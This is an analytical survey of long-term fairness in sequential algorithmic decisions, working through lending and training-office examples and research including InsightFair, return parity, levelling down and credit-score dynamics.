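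DeepLF matched or beat the earlier method on both kinds of fairness, without being given the rules. The three ordinary networks were clearly less fair, and their unfairness did not clearly decline over the ten steps, even with the constraints. This supports the view that fairness in each round does not by itself close a gap in states. The results were similar when the new policy took over only at step 10 and ran to step 19.

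DeepLF lost some accuracy, which stayed "relatively higher" for the three ordinary networks. But accuracy here means agreement with a model that imitates the original decisions, so any policy that decides differently to close the gap loses accuracy almost by definition. A lender could not use this figure to work out how much profit it would lose. The fairness results also call for caution. Hu et al. measured fairness on histories from the same generator they had used to train DeepLF, so the test would not expose errors in the generator.

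### The cost of leaving a gap open

A lender may assume that helping the disadvantaged group always costs it money. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this can be false once borrowers come back for a second loan. In one of their set-ups, a default costs the lender 5 and a repaid loan earns it 1, so it breaks even on applicants with a 5 in 6 chance of repaying, about 83%. An applicant just below that level costs almost nothing to accept. If she repays and her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, she becomes a profitable customer. The lender's expected gain in the next round from having accepted her is

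5 × (0.90 − 0.83) ≈ 0.33

If the lender refuses her, she stays below the line and it gains nothing.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies that weigh the lender's loss against the rejection rate of the worst-off group. Suppose that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves her, on average, in a state where the lender's loss is lower than if it had refused her. Then, for a policy that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy does at least as well for both the lender and the worst-off group after one round, and strictly better for one of them.

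They also simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit-score data. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. When repayment raised a score by 37.5 points, every policy that gave fairness a weight below about 0.09 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was worse than some fairer policy. When repayment added 75 or 150 points, this threshold rose to 0.19 and 0.27 respectively. At the three threshold weights, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

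The result covers a single round and concerns rejection rates, so it does not show that lenders profit from making the groups' states fully equal. Going further can be expensive. In a simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), the policy that scored best on every fairness measure, including the wealth gap, made a profit of 1.30 million, compared with 4.72 million for an alternative policy.

Valdrighi and colleagues got a different result when they aimed for equal rejection rates instead of a low rate for the worst-off group. The policy then narrowed the gap partly by rejecting more white applicants, whose cut-off rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. The lender lost good customers in the larger group, and its loss was lowest when fairness had no weight.

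### The levelling-down objection

Two groups can reach equal states if the worse-off group rises or if the better-off group falls. The Wasserstein distance between A and B is zero whether both have a skill of 10 or both have a skill of 6. An office that cared only about the distance could let A's skills decay until they matched B's. Something like this has happened in simulation, where an agent that equalised states lowered the advantaged group's utility.

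Parfit calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however that happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be better in one way, even though it would not help people who are already blind. Many people find that impossible to believe.

Most egalitarians answer that they value other things besides equality. Parfit quotes Larry Temkin, who accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, but denies that anyone should bring it about. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory can still be implausible because of what it counts as an improvement, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable. Both sides agree that nobody should level down when no one benefits. But an algorithm whose only objective is a smaller gap has no other objective to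 keep it from leveling down.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down already occurs in machine learning. In its hypothetical example, a system misses more lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can have it flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If the false alarms become too many before the gap in missed cancers closes, the developers can still close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping Black patients.

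Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that a demand for equal rates does not specify what the rate should be, so accepting everyone would satisfy it, and so would accepting no one. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the demand. The way to meet it with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain decisions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. Reports that give only the size of the gap don't show which group's rate moved. These tests cover single decisions, but a measure of long-run states that records only the difference between groups has the same weakness.

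Some losses to the better-off group are not levelling down. In the running example, A misses two units of training because B receives them. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses forced by a limited budget from losses caused by the method of enforcing fairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a college may have to cut spending on its prestigious men's teams if it can't afford to fund women's teams at the same level. They contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them, so that white residents lost their pools and Black residents gained nothing.

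### Raising the worse-off group

One answer to the objection is to reduce the gap without letting any group fall below a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a separate baseline for each group and argues that this makes levelling down impossible. Whether the gap can close then depends on the baseline. If A must not fall below its starting skill of 10, the office can give B both units for two periods and close the gap. If A must do at least as well as it would have under equal training, it has to receive one unit in every period. That leaves only one unit for B, so with a fixed budget the gap never closes.

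Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. On a standard dataset, they gradually raised the minimum rate of positive decisions for each group. The rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary equalising for the same degree of equality. But when they raised women's rate only as far as the ordinary method had, and left men's rate unchanged, the decisions were more accurate than the ordinary method's.

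Parfit's own answer is to drop equality as a goal. Under his Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe because of how high they are, whether or not anyone else is lower down. Likewise, a benefit to B matters more because B's level is low, and it would matter just as much if A did not exist. Since only absolute levels count, making A worse off is never an improvement in itself.

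The Priority View leaves open how much extra weight the worse-off should get. Suppose the office treats each point of skill as an equal benefit and values a level of skill at its square root. Raising B from 6 to 7 is then worth about 0.20, and raising A from 10 to 11 is worth about 0.15, so B gets the training first. The office keeps training B until the groups are level, as the fair-state criterion would require. But if a unit of training raised B's skill by only half a point, that gain would be worth about 0.10, and the office would train A and widen the gap. Someone who thinks the office should still train B cares about equality itself, or gives the worse-off more weight than the square root does.

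Parfit's view also differs from the fair-state criterion in applying to individuals rather than groups. It gives a member of A with a skill of 5 priority over a member of B with a skill of 7. If training helps everyone equally, the office can follow Parfit's view by training the least skilled first, regardless of group.

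## The case for judging by long-term well-being

Suppose the training office raises group B's skill to 10, the same as group A's. In the biased version of the running example, employers pay B only 0.8 per unit of skill, so B earns 8 per period and A earns 10. The groups are in the same state, but B is still worse off. People who judge fairness by long-term well-being object to this because they care less about skill itself than about what it brings, such as income. They would have the office compare the groups' returns.

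On this view, the right way to treat the groups depends on the environment. If employers pay both groups at the same rate, the office can treat them alike once B has caught up. If employers pay B less for the same skill, B needs a skill of 12.5 to earn what A earns with 10. If A keeps training, B needs 1.25 units for every unit A gets, or the pay gap opens again. While the bias lasts, the office has to give up both equal treatment and equal skill.

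### Equal returns as a requirement

Wen and colleagues required equal returns in their lending model, which they later published as *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2021). Because they keep the applicants' reward separate from the bank's, they can first require fairness to applicants and then let the bank earn as much as it can. The requirement is

E[ρ | majority] = E[ρ | minority]

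where ρ is the applicants' reward, averaged over all periods with later ones discounted. Since only a loan offer counts, each side is roughly the share of the time that members of the group receive one.

Wen and colleagues simulated the model with some values from American credit-score data and others chosen by hand, including the harm that a refusal does. A race-blind policy earned the bank a reward of 10.43 but left a gap of 42 percentage points between the groups. A policy that had to keep the gap within 10 points earned 10.40, about 0.3% less. A method with the same limit that ignored how loans change later applicants ended with a gap of 14 points. Offering everyone a loan with the same probability removed the gap and cut the bank's reward to 10.00.

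That last policy is always available in the lending model because an applicant's reward depends only on the decision. When the reward also depends on the state, as pay depends on skill, equal returns may be impossible. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which one group starts in a state that brings a reward every period and the other starts in a state that brings none. No decision can move anyone between the states, so the gap in returns is permanent.

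Chi and colleagues use the name return parity for the requirement that the groups' expected returns differ by no more than a small amount. They prove an upper limit on the difference, which in simplified notation is

gap in returns ≤ (Δr + R·Δπ + Δs) / (1 − γ)

Here Δr is the largest difference in what the groups get for the same state and decision, Δπ measures how differently the policy treats them in the same state, and Δs is the distance between the states they pass through. R is the largest possible reward. The fair-decision criterion, read as one rule for everyone, makes Δπ zero, and equal states in every period make Δs zero. But the decision-maker has no control over Δr. If both groups stay at a skill of 10, the highest in the example, and get the same decisions, Δr is 2. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 2 / 0.1 = 20, which equals the gap in their returns.

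This is only an upper limit, so equal returns are still possible in a biased environment. Raising B's skill to 12.5, for example, closes the pay gap even though it makes Δs larger. Chi and colleagues instead assume that the groups' rewards are about the same, and their algorithm brings the groups' states closer together.

They tested it on simulated users built from film ratings in MovieLens and book ratings in Book-Crossing. A program recommended 32 items to each user, and the user's rating of each item was the reward. The groups were men and women in one test and younger and older users in two others. In all three tests, bringing the groups' states together more often reduced the gap in returns but lowered the overall return.

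How to add up rewards over time is a matter of dispute. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, object to comparing approval rates period by period and then summing the differences. They give this example:

| | Blue applicants | Blue approved | Red applicants | Red approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Period 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

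Both groups have the same approval rate in each period, 0% and then 100%, so the differences sum to zero. Yet over both periods the bank approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red applicants. Xu and colleagues instead divide each group's total approvals by its total applications. They direct the objection at both Wen and colleagues and Chi and colleagues, but it applies only when the number of applicants changes. In Wen and colleagues' model, the same people apply in every period, so both methods give the same result.

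### Splitting the gap into its causes

A gap in returns doesn't reveal its own cause. Deng and colleagues divide it into a part that comes from the reward mechanism and a part that comes from the groups' states and the decisions about them. They begin with the reward gap in a single period, which they call the total effect (TE) of the sensitive attribute:

TE = E[R(z₁)] − E[R(z₀)]

R(z) is what the reward would be if the group characteristic were z and everything it affects changed accordingly. In the biased running example, z₁ stands for group A and z₀ for group B. At the starting skills, A earns 10 and B earns 4.8, so the total effect is 5.2.

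To divide it, they imagine a mixed case in which employers pay B's members at A's rate, while their skill and training stay as they are. The reward in this case is R(z₁, S(z₀), D(z₀)), where S(z₀) and D(z₀) are the state and decision that B would have had anyway. For a skill of 6 it is 6. The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) both compare this mixed case with a real one:

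NDE = E[R(z₁, S(z₀), D(z₀))] − E[R(z₀)] = 6 − 4.8 = 1.2

NIE = E[R(z₁, S(z₀), D(z₀))] − E[R(z₁)] = 6 − 10 = −4

TE = NDE − NIE = 1.2 + 4 = 5.2

So 1.2 of the gap comes from the employers' bias and 4 from the difference in skill. The indirect effect is negative because it measures what A would lose by having B's skill, so subtracting it gives a positive share of the gap.

Deng and colleagues' Theorem 1 adds up these effects over time:

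TE(Gₜ) = Σ γᵏ (NDE − NIE)

As printed, the effects are the same in every period. The proof justifies this by pointing out that the reward function doesn't change over time. But the effects also depend on the groups' states, which do change. Suppose the office gives B both units of training for two periods:

| | B's skill | A's pay | B's pay | Pay gap | Direct part | Skill part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
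| Start | 6 | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| After one period | 8 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| After two periods | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The employers' rule is the same throughout, but the direct part grows because B has more skill for them to underpay. The formula therefore needs a time index on each effect:

TE(Gₜ) = Σ γᵏ (NDEₜ₊ₖ − NIEₜ₊ₖ)

The difference can be large. If we count the starting gap as the first term, keep both skills at 10 after the second period and set γ to 0.9, the gap in returns is about 24.6. Using the starting effects in every period would give a gap of 52.

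The split also depends on whose state we hold fixed. If we compare the two pay rates at A's skill of 10 instead of B's skill of 6, the employers' bias accounts for 2 of the starting gap and skill for 3.2. Deng and colleagues' choice is suited to measuring what B's members would gain now if employers stopped underpaying them, but less suited to measuring how much of the whole gap the bias explains.

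In one of Deng and colleagues' own illustrations, the reward is either 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 rises with group membership, state and decision, each with the same weight. In one setting, the direct effect raises the probability from 50% to 95%, which leaves less than 5 percentage points for the state and decision together. Deng and colleagues take such cases to suggest that the inequality comes mainly from the environment. But if we change the state and decision first in their formula, they raise the probability from 50% to 99.8%, which leaves almost nothing for the direct effect. Either change brings the probability close to its ceiling, so whichever comes first accounts for nearly all of the increase.

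Another limitation of the indirect effect, which Deng and colleagues point out, is that it combines the difference in skill with any difference in the decisions, so it can't separate an inherited gap from a decision-maker's discrimination. Lear and Zhang isolate the decision-maker's part by comparing the policy with an imaginary one that refuses everybody. Any difference in the groups' gains under constant refusal comes from the environment alone. The rest of the difference comes from the policy, partly through its immediate effect on people's qualifications and partly through the later states it leads them to. When Lear and Zhang trained lending policies to equalise the gains, the immediate part changed more than the delayed part, which suggests that the delayed effects are harder to correct.

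### When to compensate and when to treat alike

Deng and colleagues' policy advice depends on whether the environment satisfies dynamics fairness, the absence of bias in both rewards and transitions. If it doesn't, they consider unequal treatment necessary for equal long-term well-being. In a fair environment, they would use unequal treatment only until the inherited gap closes, because continuing it would open a new gap in the other direction.

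This makes the choice between the other two criteria partly a factual question. An official who learns that employers pay B less has a reason to compensate, and one who learns that they pay both groups alike has a reason to stop once skills are equal. Defenders of equal treatment can accept these facts and still reject the conclusion, because they don't think the office is responsible for what employers do. Deng and colleagues describe their result as a mathematical justification for compensatory policies, but the mathematics only shows what equal returns require and gives no reason to want them.

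The advice also needs qualifying, because an environment violates dynamics fairness if it favours either group, including the one that starts behind. If employers paid B a premium large enough to offset its lower skill, the groups could have equal pay without any help from the office. Two biases can also offset each other, for example if B earns less for the same skill but learns faster from the same training.

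### The InsightFair planner

Deng and colleagues turned this advice into an algorithm called InsightFair. It first trains several neural networks on data from random decisions to predict the next state and reward from the present state, the decision and the group. Using several networks gives a measure of how uncertain the predictions are. The algorithm then uses these networks and a formula for estimating direct effects from data to check whether the environment is fair.

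In each period, the program measures the difference between the groups' current states. If the environment is fair and the difference is below a threshold, which experts set for each application, it considers only plans that give both groups the same sequence of decisions. Otherwise it generates a separate sequence for each group. The networks simulate what each plan would lead to over the next several periods, and each plan gets a score:

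score = total return − λ × well-being gap

The weight λ sets how much the gap matters. The program keeps the best-scoring plans, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this a fixed number of times. It then carries out only the first decision of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again from the new state. After each round of learning, it retrains the networks on the data it has collected and checks the environment again.

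The pseudocode that Deng and colleagues print reverses one of the rules above. It sets a flag to 1 when the environment is unfair, and that value makes the planner require the same decisions for both groups. Taken literally, this would forbid compensation exactly where they consider it necessary. The main text describes the rule correctly, and the steps above follow it. The printed score also subtracts the signed gap, so a plan that put B ahead of A would earn a bonus. A planner that aims at equality needs to subtract the absolute size of the gap instead.

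An invented choice between three plans illustrates the role of λ:

| Plan | A's return | B's return | Total | Gap | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 22 | 48 | 4 | 46 | 36 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With a weight of 0.5, the planner chooses plan 2, which gives B a little more and A somewhat less than plan 1. With a weight of 3, it chooses plan 3, in which A loses 10 compared with plan 1 and B gains nothing.

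### The planning experiments

Deng and colleagues compared InsightFair with three other planners. PETS, an existing method, learns a model of the environment and plans with it but ignores fairness. Deng and colleagues also adapted PETS to each of the rival criteria. Fair-A must take the same actions for both groups, and Fair-S must keep the groups' states close together.

The experiments used two simulated environments, Allocation and Lending. In Allocation, a city sends resources to two sites with problems such as rat infestations. A site's state is its incident rate, which falls if the city deals with more than half of the incidents and rises otherwise. The reward is the negative of the sum of missed incidents and resource costs. In Lending, the state is a group's distribution over five credit-score bands, and a bank sets a minimum score for each group. Borrowers move up a band when they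 repay a loan and down a band when they default. The reward is the interest on the loans minus the cost of defaults.

Averaged over Deng and colleagues' five runs, InsightFair had a much smaller well-being gap than PETS and Fair-A in the biased version of Allocation, with a slightly lower return. Fair-S also reduced the gap, but by lowering the advantaged group's utility, and its return fell. In the biased version of Lending, InsightFair had the smallest gap and a return comparable to the others. Fair-A did worst of the four planners there because it couldn't adapt its decisions to differences in how the two groups' scores changed.

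The unbiased versions tested whether the planners would treat the groups alike once their states were close. PETS kept making different decisions for the two groups in both environments. In Lending, Fair-S brought the groups' states closer but treated the groups differently throughout. Fair-A treated the groups identically, but the gap between their states grew, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting scores and to chance in who repaid. InsightFair made the same decisions for both groups whenever their states were close enough.

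That last result follows largely from InsightFair's design, which considers only identical decisions once the states are within the threshold. The more informative finding is that InsightFair brought the states close enough for this rule to apply. Some of the difference in PETS's decisions may also be noise, because PETS searches randomly and separately for each group's plan.

Deng and colleagues never tested InsightFair on an important case, a group that faces both bias and an inherited gap, as group B does in the running example. Both groups started in the same state in the biased versions of the experiments, and only the unbiased versions had an inherited gap. The bias was also mild. The settings that controlled it were between a twentieth and a tenth of the largest values in their separate tests of whether the method could detect bias.

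All of this evidence comes from simulations with two groups that do not interact, but in the running example, each unit of training for B is a unit that A doesn't get. Outside a simulation, the groups may also compete for the same jobs, so raising B's skill would lower A's chances of promotion. A planner would have to predict these effects too, and compensation might harm the advantaged group more than it did in the experiments.

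### Whose well-being the return measures

The Lending experiment has a more basic problem. Its reward is interest minus default costs, which is what the bank earns from each group, so the "well-being gap" is a gap in the bank's earnings. If the bank charged one group more interest and its members kept repaying, that group would count as better off. Equal returns therefore don't show that borrowers in the two groups do equally well.

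The reward in Allocation comes closer to measuring people's welfare, since residents do suffer from missed incidents. But it also subtracts a penalty for the resources each site receives, so extra help for a badly infested site lowers that site's measured well-being unless it prevents enough incidents to offset the penalty.

Keeping the two sides' rewards separate avoids this confusion, but someone still has to decide what counts as good for borrowers. In Wen and colleagues' model, a loan offer is worth 1 to the applicant even if she later defaults. Valdrighi and colleagues use separate cost tables for the lender and the applicants. In one version of the applicants' table, every refusal counts as a cost, and in another, only the refusal of someone who would have repaid does. Neither version includes a cost to the borrower when a loan ends in default, so the harm appears only later, in her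 lower credit score. An advocate of the fair-state criterion could reasonably prefer comparing credit scores, which lenders already record, to relying on a measure of well-being that leaves out defaults.

When rewards are added over time, the compensation due to a disadvantaged group also depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose group A earns 10 in each of two periods and group B earns 5 in the first. For the returns to be equal, B has to earn about 15.6 in the second period if γ is 0.9, and 20 if γ is 0.5. If the periods are decades, many of the people who earned 5 will not be there to earn the higher amount, so the groups can have equal returns even though those people were never compensated.

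Deng and colleagues' measure avoids part of this difficulty because, at each point, it compares only the returns the groups can expect from then on. But B then has no claim to compensation for pay it lost earlier, unless the loss still affects its present skill or future pay.

### Equalising returns without lowering them

Levelling down can produce equal returns, just as it can produce equal states. In the choice between three plans, a large weight on the gap led to a plan that hurt A without helping B. Chi and colleagues' method carries a similar risk because, each time it brings the groups' states together, it adjusts only how the program represents the group with the higher return. They did this partly to avoid harming the group with the lower return.

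Someone can care about long-term well-being without making equality the goal. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes choosing the policy that maximises a welfare function, which combines everyone's returns into one number. The basic requirement is monotonicity, which means that raising one person's return must not make the total worse if nobody else loses. A suitable family of functions is the generalised mean:

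W = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The v's are the individual returns. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ignores how the returns are distributed. Lower values of p give more weight to people with low returns. When p is −1, plan 1 scores 24, plan 2 about 23.8 and plan 3 20. When p is −3, plan 2 scores higher than plan 1, with about 23.7 against 23.1. Plan 3 still scores 20, and it can't beat plan 1 at any value of p, because B does no better than under plan 1 and A does worse.

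A stricter alternative is to choose the plan with the highest return for the worst-off group. This selects plan 2, because B gets 22 in it. Under the same rule, the training office would keep helping B until further help could not raise B's return, or until A became the worse-off group. The rule would not require the office to let A's skills decay.

Under these alternatives, a gap is not unfair in itself. If A's return could rise from 26 to 40 without lowering B's, the generalised mean would improve and the return of the worst-off group would stay the same. Under return parity, the change would be for the worse because it would widen the gap.

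### Reasons to keep looking at states

A decision-maker can also satisfy return parity in ways that leave the disadvantaged group dependent on it. Instead of training B, the office could top up B's pay every period to match A's. The returns would be equal while the payments lasted, but B's skill would still be 6, and the full pay gap would reappear as soon as the office ran out of money.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, defend the focus on states for a related reason. Their criterion limits the difference between the groups' average scores, which requires the decision-maker to invest in the group with the lower average. In lending, this can mean accepting applicants on whom the bank expects to lose money but whose scores are likely to rise. They argue that this prevents feedback loops in which a low score leads to decisions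 that keep it low. They also find that the decision-maker's loss can be very large in a single round but can stay small over many rounds if the decision-maker invests early.

However, their model assumes that two people with the same score have the same chance of success and gain or lose the same number of points, whatever their group. Equal scores then lead to equal prospects, so someone who cares about returns has little reason to object. Jabbari and Wang do not show that equal states are enough when the environment rewards the groups differently.

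Another objection concerns effort. Gohar and colleagues class return parity as "cumulative group fairness" and describe a separate family of measures that compare how much effort each group needs to reach the same result. Compensation doesn't make the running example fair by those measures, because B's members must reach a skill of 12.5, a quarter more than A's, to earn as much. Even then, they are underpaid for their skill, and training won't change the rate employers offer them.

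## Whether equal treatment closes an inherited gap

If employers pay groups A and B at the same rate, the pay gap always equals the skill gap. The skill gap has so far stayed at 4 under equal training only because the example assumes that nobody forgets anything and that people gain skill only from the office's training. Under other assumptions, equal training can close or widen the gap.

### The gap equation

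Suppose each group's skill follows the rule

next skill = L × skill + training + g

L is the share of present skill that carries over to the next period. If people forget a tenth of what they know, L is 0.9. L can also be above 1, for example if skilled workers get jobs that teach them more. The term g is whatever the group gains or loses each period apart from this, at school, at home or at work. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives

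next gap = L × gap + (A's training − B's training) + (A's g − B's g)

The three terms match the three sources of inequality: the inherited gap, the decisions and a biased transition. When training is equal, the middle term is zero. If g is also equal, the gap is multiplied by L each period, so after t periods it is 4 × Lᵗ. If A's g is larger by an amount b and L is below 1, the gap moves towards b / (1 − L).

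| L | A's g − B's g | Gap after one period | Gap after ten periods | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 4.2 | 6.5 | grows without limit |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5 |

In the second row, if g is zero, A stays at 10 because it learns one point per period and forgets one. B has less to forget, so it forgets less than one point per period and climbs from 6 to 8.6 in ten periods. In the last row, if B loses an extra half point per period, its skill falls from 6 towards 5 despite equal training.

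Even in the favourable case, how quickly the gap closes depends on the length of a period. With L at 0.9, the gap takes about six and a half periods to halve. If a period is a year, most people in B will live to see that, but if it is a generation of 25 years, halving takes more than 160 years.

### Temporary and permanent compensation

Compensation for an inherited gap can be temporary. With L at 1, giving B both units for two periods closes the gap, as before. With L at 0.9, giving B both units cuts the gap to 1.6 in one period, and in the next period B needs only 1.44 units more than A to close it.

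If L is above 1, delay can make the gap impossible to close. With L at 1.05, a gap of 40 grows by 2 each period, and the office can reduce it by at most 2 by giving B both units. After 48 periods of equal training the gap exceeds 40, and no division of the two units can then shrink it.

A biased transition needs compensation for as long as the bias lasts. If A's g is half a point higher, B needs half a unit more training than A in every period to stay level, so the office must give B 1.25 of the two units and A 0.75. If the office goes back to equal training, the gap reopens. With L at 0.9, the gap reaches 3.3 points after ten periods, and with L at 1, it grows by half a point per period forever.

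This difference matters to people who favour equal treatment but would accept exceptions, because two periods of unequal training are an exception and unequal training with no end date is not. Rather than accept the latter, they may prefer to remove the bias itself. If B's members learn less because they lack childcare, the office could pay for childcare for any trainee who needs it, which would require no rule based on group.

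### What a group-blind rule does to the gap

In the calculations above, both groups get the same amount of training. If equal treatment means only that the office applies the same rule to everyone, the gap can change even with L at 1. Consider two rules that don't use group membership. If the office trains whoever has less skill, it gives both units to B and closes the gap in two periods. If it trains whoever has more skill, it gives both units to A, and the gap reaches 12 after four periods.

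More generally, a rule that responds to skill changes how fast the gap grows or shrinks. Suppose the office gives the less skilled group more training, and the difference is a fraction k of the gap. The gap equation becomes

next gap = (L − k) × gap + (A's g − B's g)

If k is a quarter and L is 1, B gets 1.5 units and A gets 0.5 in the first period, and the gap falls from 4 to 3. After ten periods it is about 0.2. If the transition is biased by half a point, the gap settles at 2 instead of zero. B then gets 1.25 units and A gets 0.75, the same split that permanent compensation required. This rule can limit the effect of the bias but cannot remove it, because B gets half a unit more than A only when it is 2 points behind.

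Banks and selective colleges usually accept the applicants with the best prospects, so they are more like the office that trains the more skilled. For them, a group-blind rule can easily widen a gap.

### The delayed impact of a loan

Training always helps in the running example, but a loan can leave the borrower worse off. Liu and colleagues write the expected change in the score of a borrower who repays with probability p as

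Δ = c₊ × p + c₋ × (1 − p)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the loss from defaulting. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if p is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at four-fifths. Applicants between those two levels would benefit from loans that the bank refuses.

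Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank with one threshold for everyone never lowers a group's average score, assuming the bank is always stricter than the borrower's own interest would require. But the bank can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose 60% of A and 30% of B are above the threshold, and each loan adds 30 points on average. A's average rises by 18 points and B's by 9, so the gap grows by 9. If each refusal also lowered the applicant's score by 50 points, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' simulations, the gap would grow by a further 15 points, because the bank refuses a larger share of B.

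Requiring the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate can narrow the gap, because it reaches applicants the bank would otherwise refuse. As the bank lends to more of B, starting with its safest applicants, B's average score rises until the bank reaches people who repay two-thirds of the time. Beyond that point each new loan lowers the average, which eventually falls below its starting level. A fall this large is more likely when B is small, because the bank then loses little by lending too much to B and a lot by refusing good customers in A, so it equalises the rates mostly by raising B's.

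Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, lending to the same share of each group lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Lending to the same share of those in each group who would repay did not, and neither did maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent less to everyone, and none of the three policies lowered the average. The two equal-share policies do harm less often if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then starts out lending that group too little.

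They suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of profit. To do this, the bank needs a good forecast of how loans affect people, which depends partly on knowing the size of the rewards and penalties in the scoring system. Valdrighi and colleagues use three values for the gain from repayment (37.5, 75 and 150 points), for which a loan raises the expected score when the probability of repayment is above 80%, 67% and 50% respectively. A lender that assumed the wrong value could harm the people it meant to help.

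### Where the groups settle

Results for a single round don't show where the groups end up. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model by Mouzannar and colleagues in which an institution selects everyone above a threshold, and the selection changes the share of qualified people in each group in the next period. They found conditions under which an institution that maximises its own utility brings the groups to equality. In some of those cases, requiring equal selection rates breaks the equality. In cases they consider more realistic, the unconstrained institution leaves a gap that equal selection rates can close, but the groups may then settle at a lower level of qualification than before.

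Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, reached a more favourable result for equal treatment. They describe each group by the distribution of its members' chances of repaying a loan. If a share p of the group is above the bank's threshold, and those people repay with an average probability of m, the group's average chance of repaying in the next period is

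next average = β × p × m + ν × (1 − p)

Borrowers pull the average towards m, reduced slightly by β because a default does more harm than a repayment does good. People the bank refuses pull it towards a low value, ν. For example, suppose the chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2. Half the group gets loans and repays 75% of the time on average, so the next average is about 0.47.

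Williams and Kolter prove that under any fixed threshold, a group's average settles at a single value wherever it starts. Two groups with the same β and ν that face the same threshold therefore end up with the same average. Their model behaves like the gap equation with L below 1 and no biased transition, so it supports equal treatment only where both conditions hold.

Groups may also become equal at a low level. In simulations of the model with American credit data, a common threshold brought Black and white borrowers to the same average but left both groups worse off than any other policy tested. Equalizing lending rates among people who would repay made both groups better off. Equalizing overall lending rates harmed white borrowers at first, but eventually both groups were better off than white borrowers had been at the start.

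A patient lender, one that values future as well as current profit, can create a lasting gap in the same model. A lender that considers only the current period sets the same threshold for everyone, 1 / (1 + R), where R is the interest rate. At 25% interest, the threshold is 0.8. A patient lender may lend at a loss to a group it expects to improve enough to recover the loss, and give up on a group it expects to improve too little. In one of Williams and Kolter's examples, any group that starts with an average of at least 0.76 settles at 0.976, and any group that starts lower settles at 0.617.

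It's debatable whether this lender treats the groups equally. It uses one formula for both, which depends only on a group's average. But two people with the same chance of repaying can face different thresholds because their groups have different averages. The lender therefore satisfies the same-rule reading only if "state" refers to the group rather than the person.

Williams and Kolter also give a proof, though a less secure one, that the groups reach equality under a range of fairness rules with separate thresholds, including equal lending rates. They argue that if the lower group is moving toward the higher level and the higher group toward the lower one, their averages must meet on the way. But in a model with separate periods, the averages could cross between one period and the next without being equal in either.

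Convergence fails if the lender predicts repayment less accurately for one group. Its decisions about that group are then closer to random, and the same threshold leads the two groups to different long-run averages. A group with short credit histories could stay behind for this reason even if the lender applied the same rule to everyone and economic conditions were the same for both groups. Williams and Kolter note that in Mouzannar and colleagues' model, the groups can still reach equality under some kinds of misjudgement, so this conclusion depends on the model.

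In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2020) modeled people moving between being qualified and unqualified, while the scores typical of each condition stay fixed. They found that the usual fairness constraints can either promote equality or worsen the disparity, depending on how acceptance affects people. If a loan or a college place helps people become qualified, accepting more of the disadvantaged group tends to help it catch up. If acceptance makes people less motivated to stay qualified, the same policy can hold the group back.

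### Investing in everyone who would improve

Jabbari and Wang (2026) show that a lender can make its early investments under a group-blind rule and still narrow the gap, by accepting every applicant whose score is likely to rise. With Liu and colleagues' numbers, the lender would accept everyone in both groups whose repayment probability is above two-thirds.

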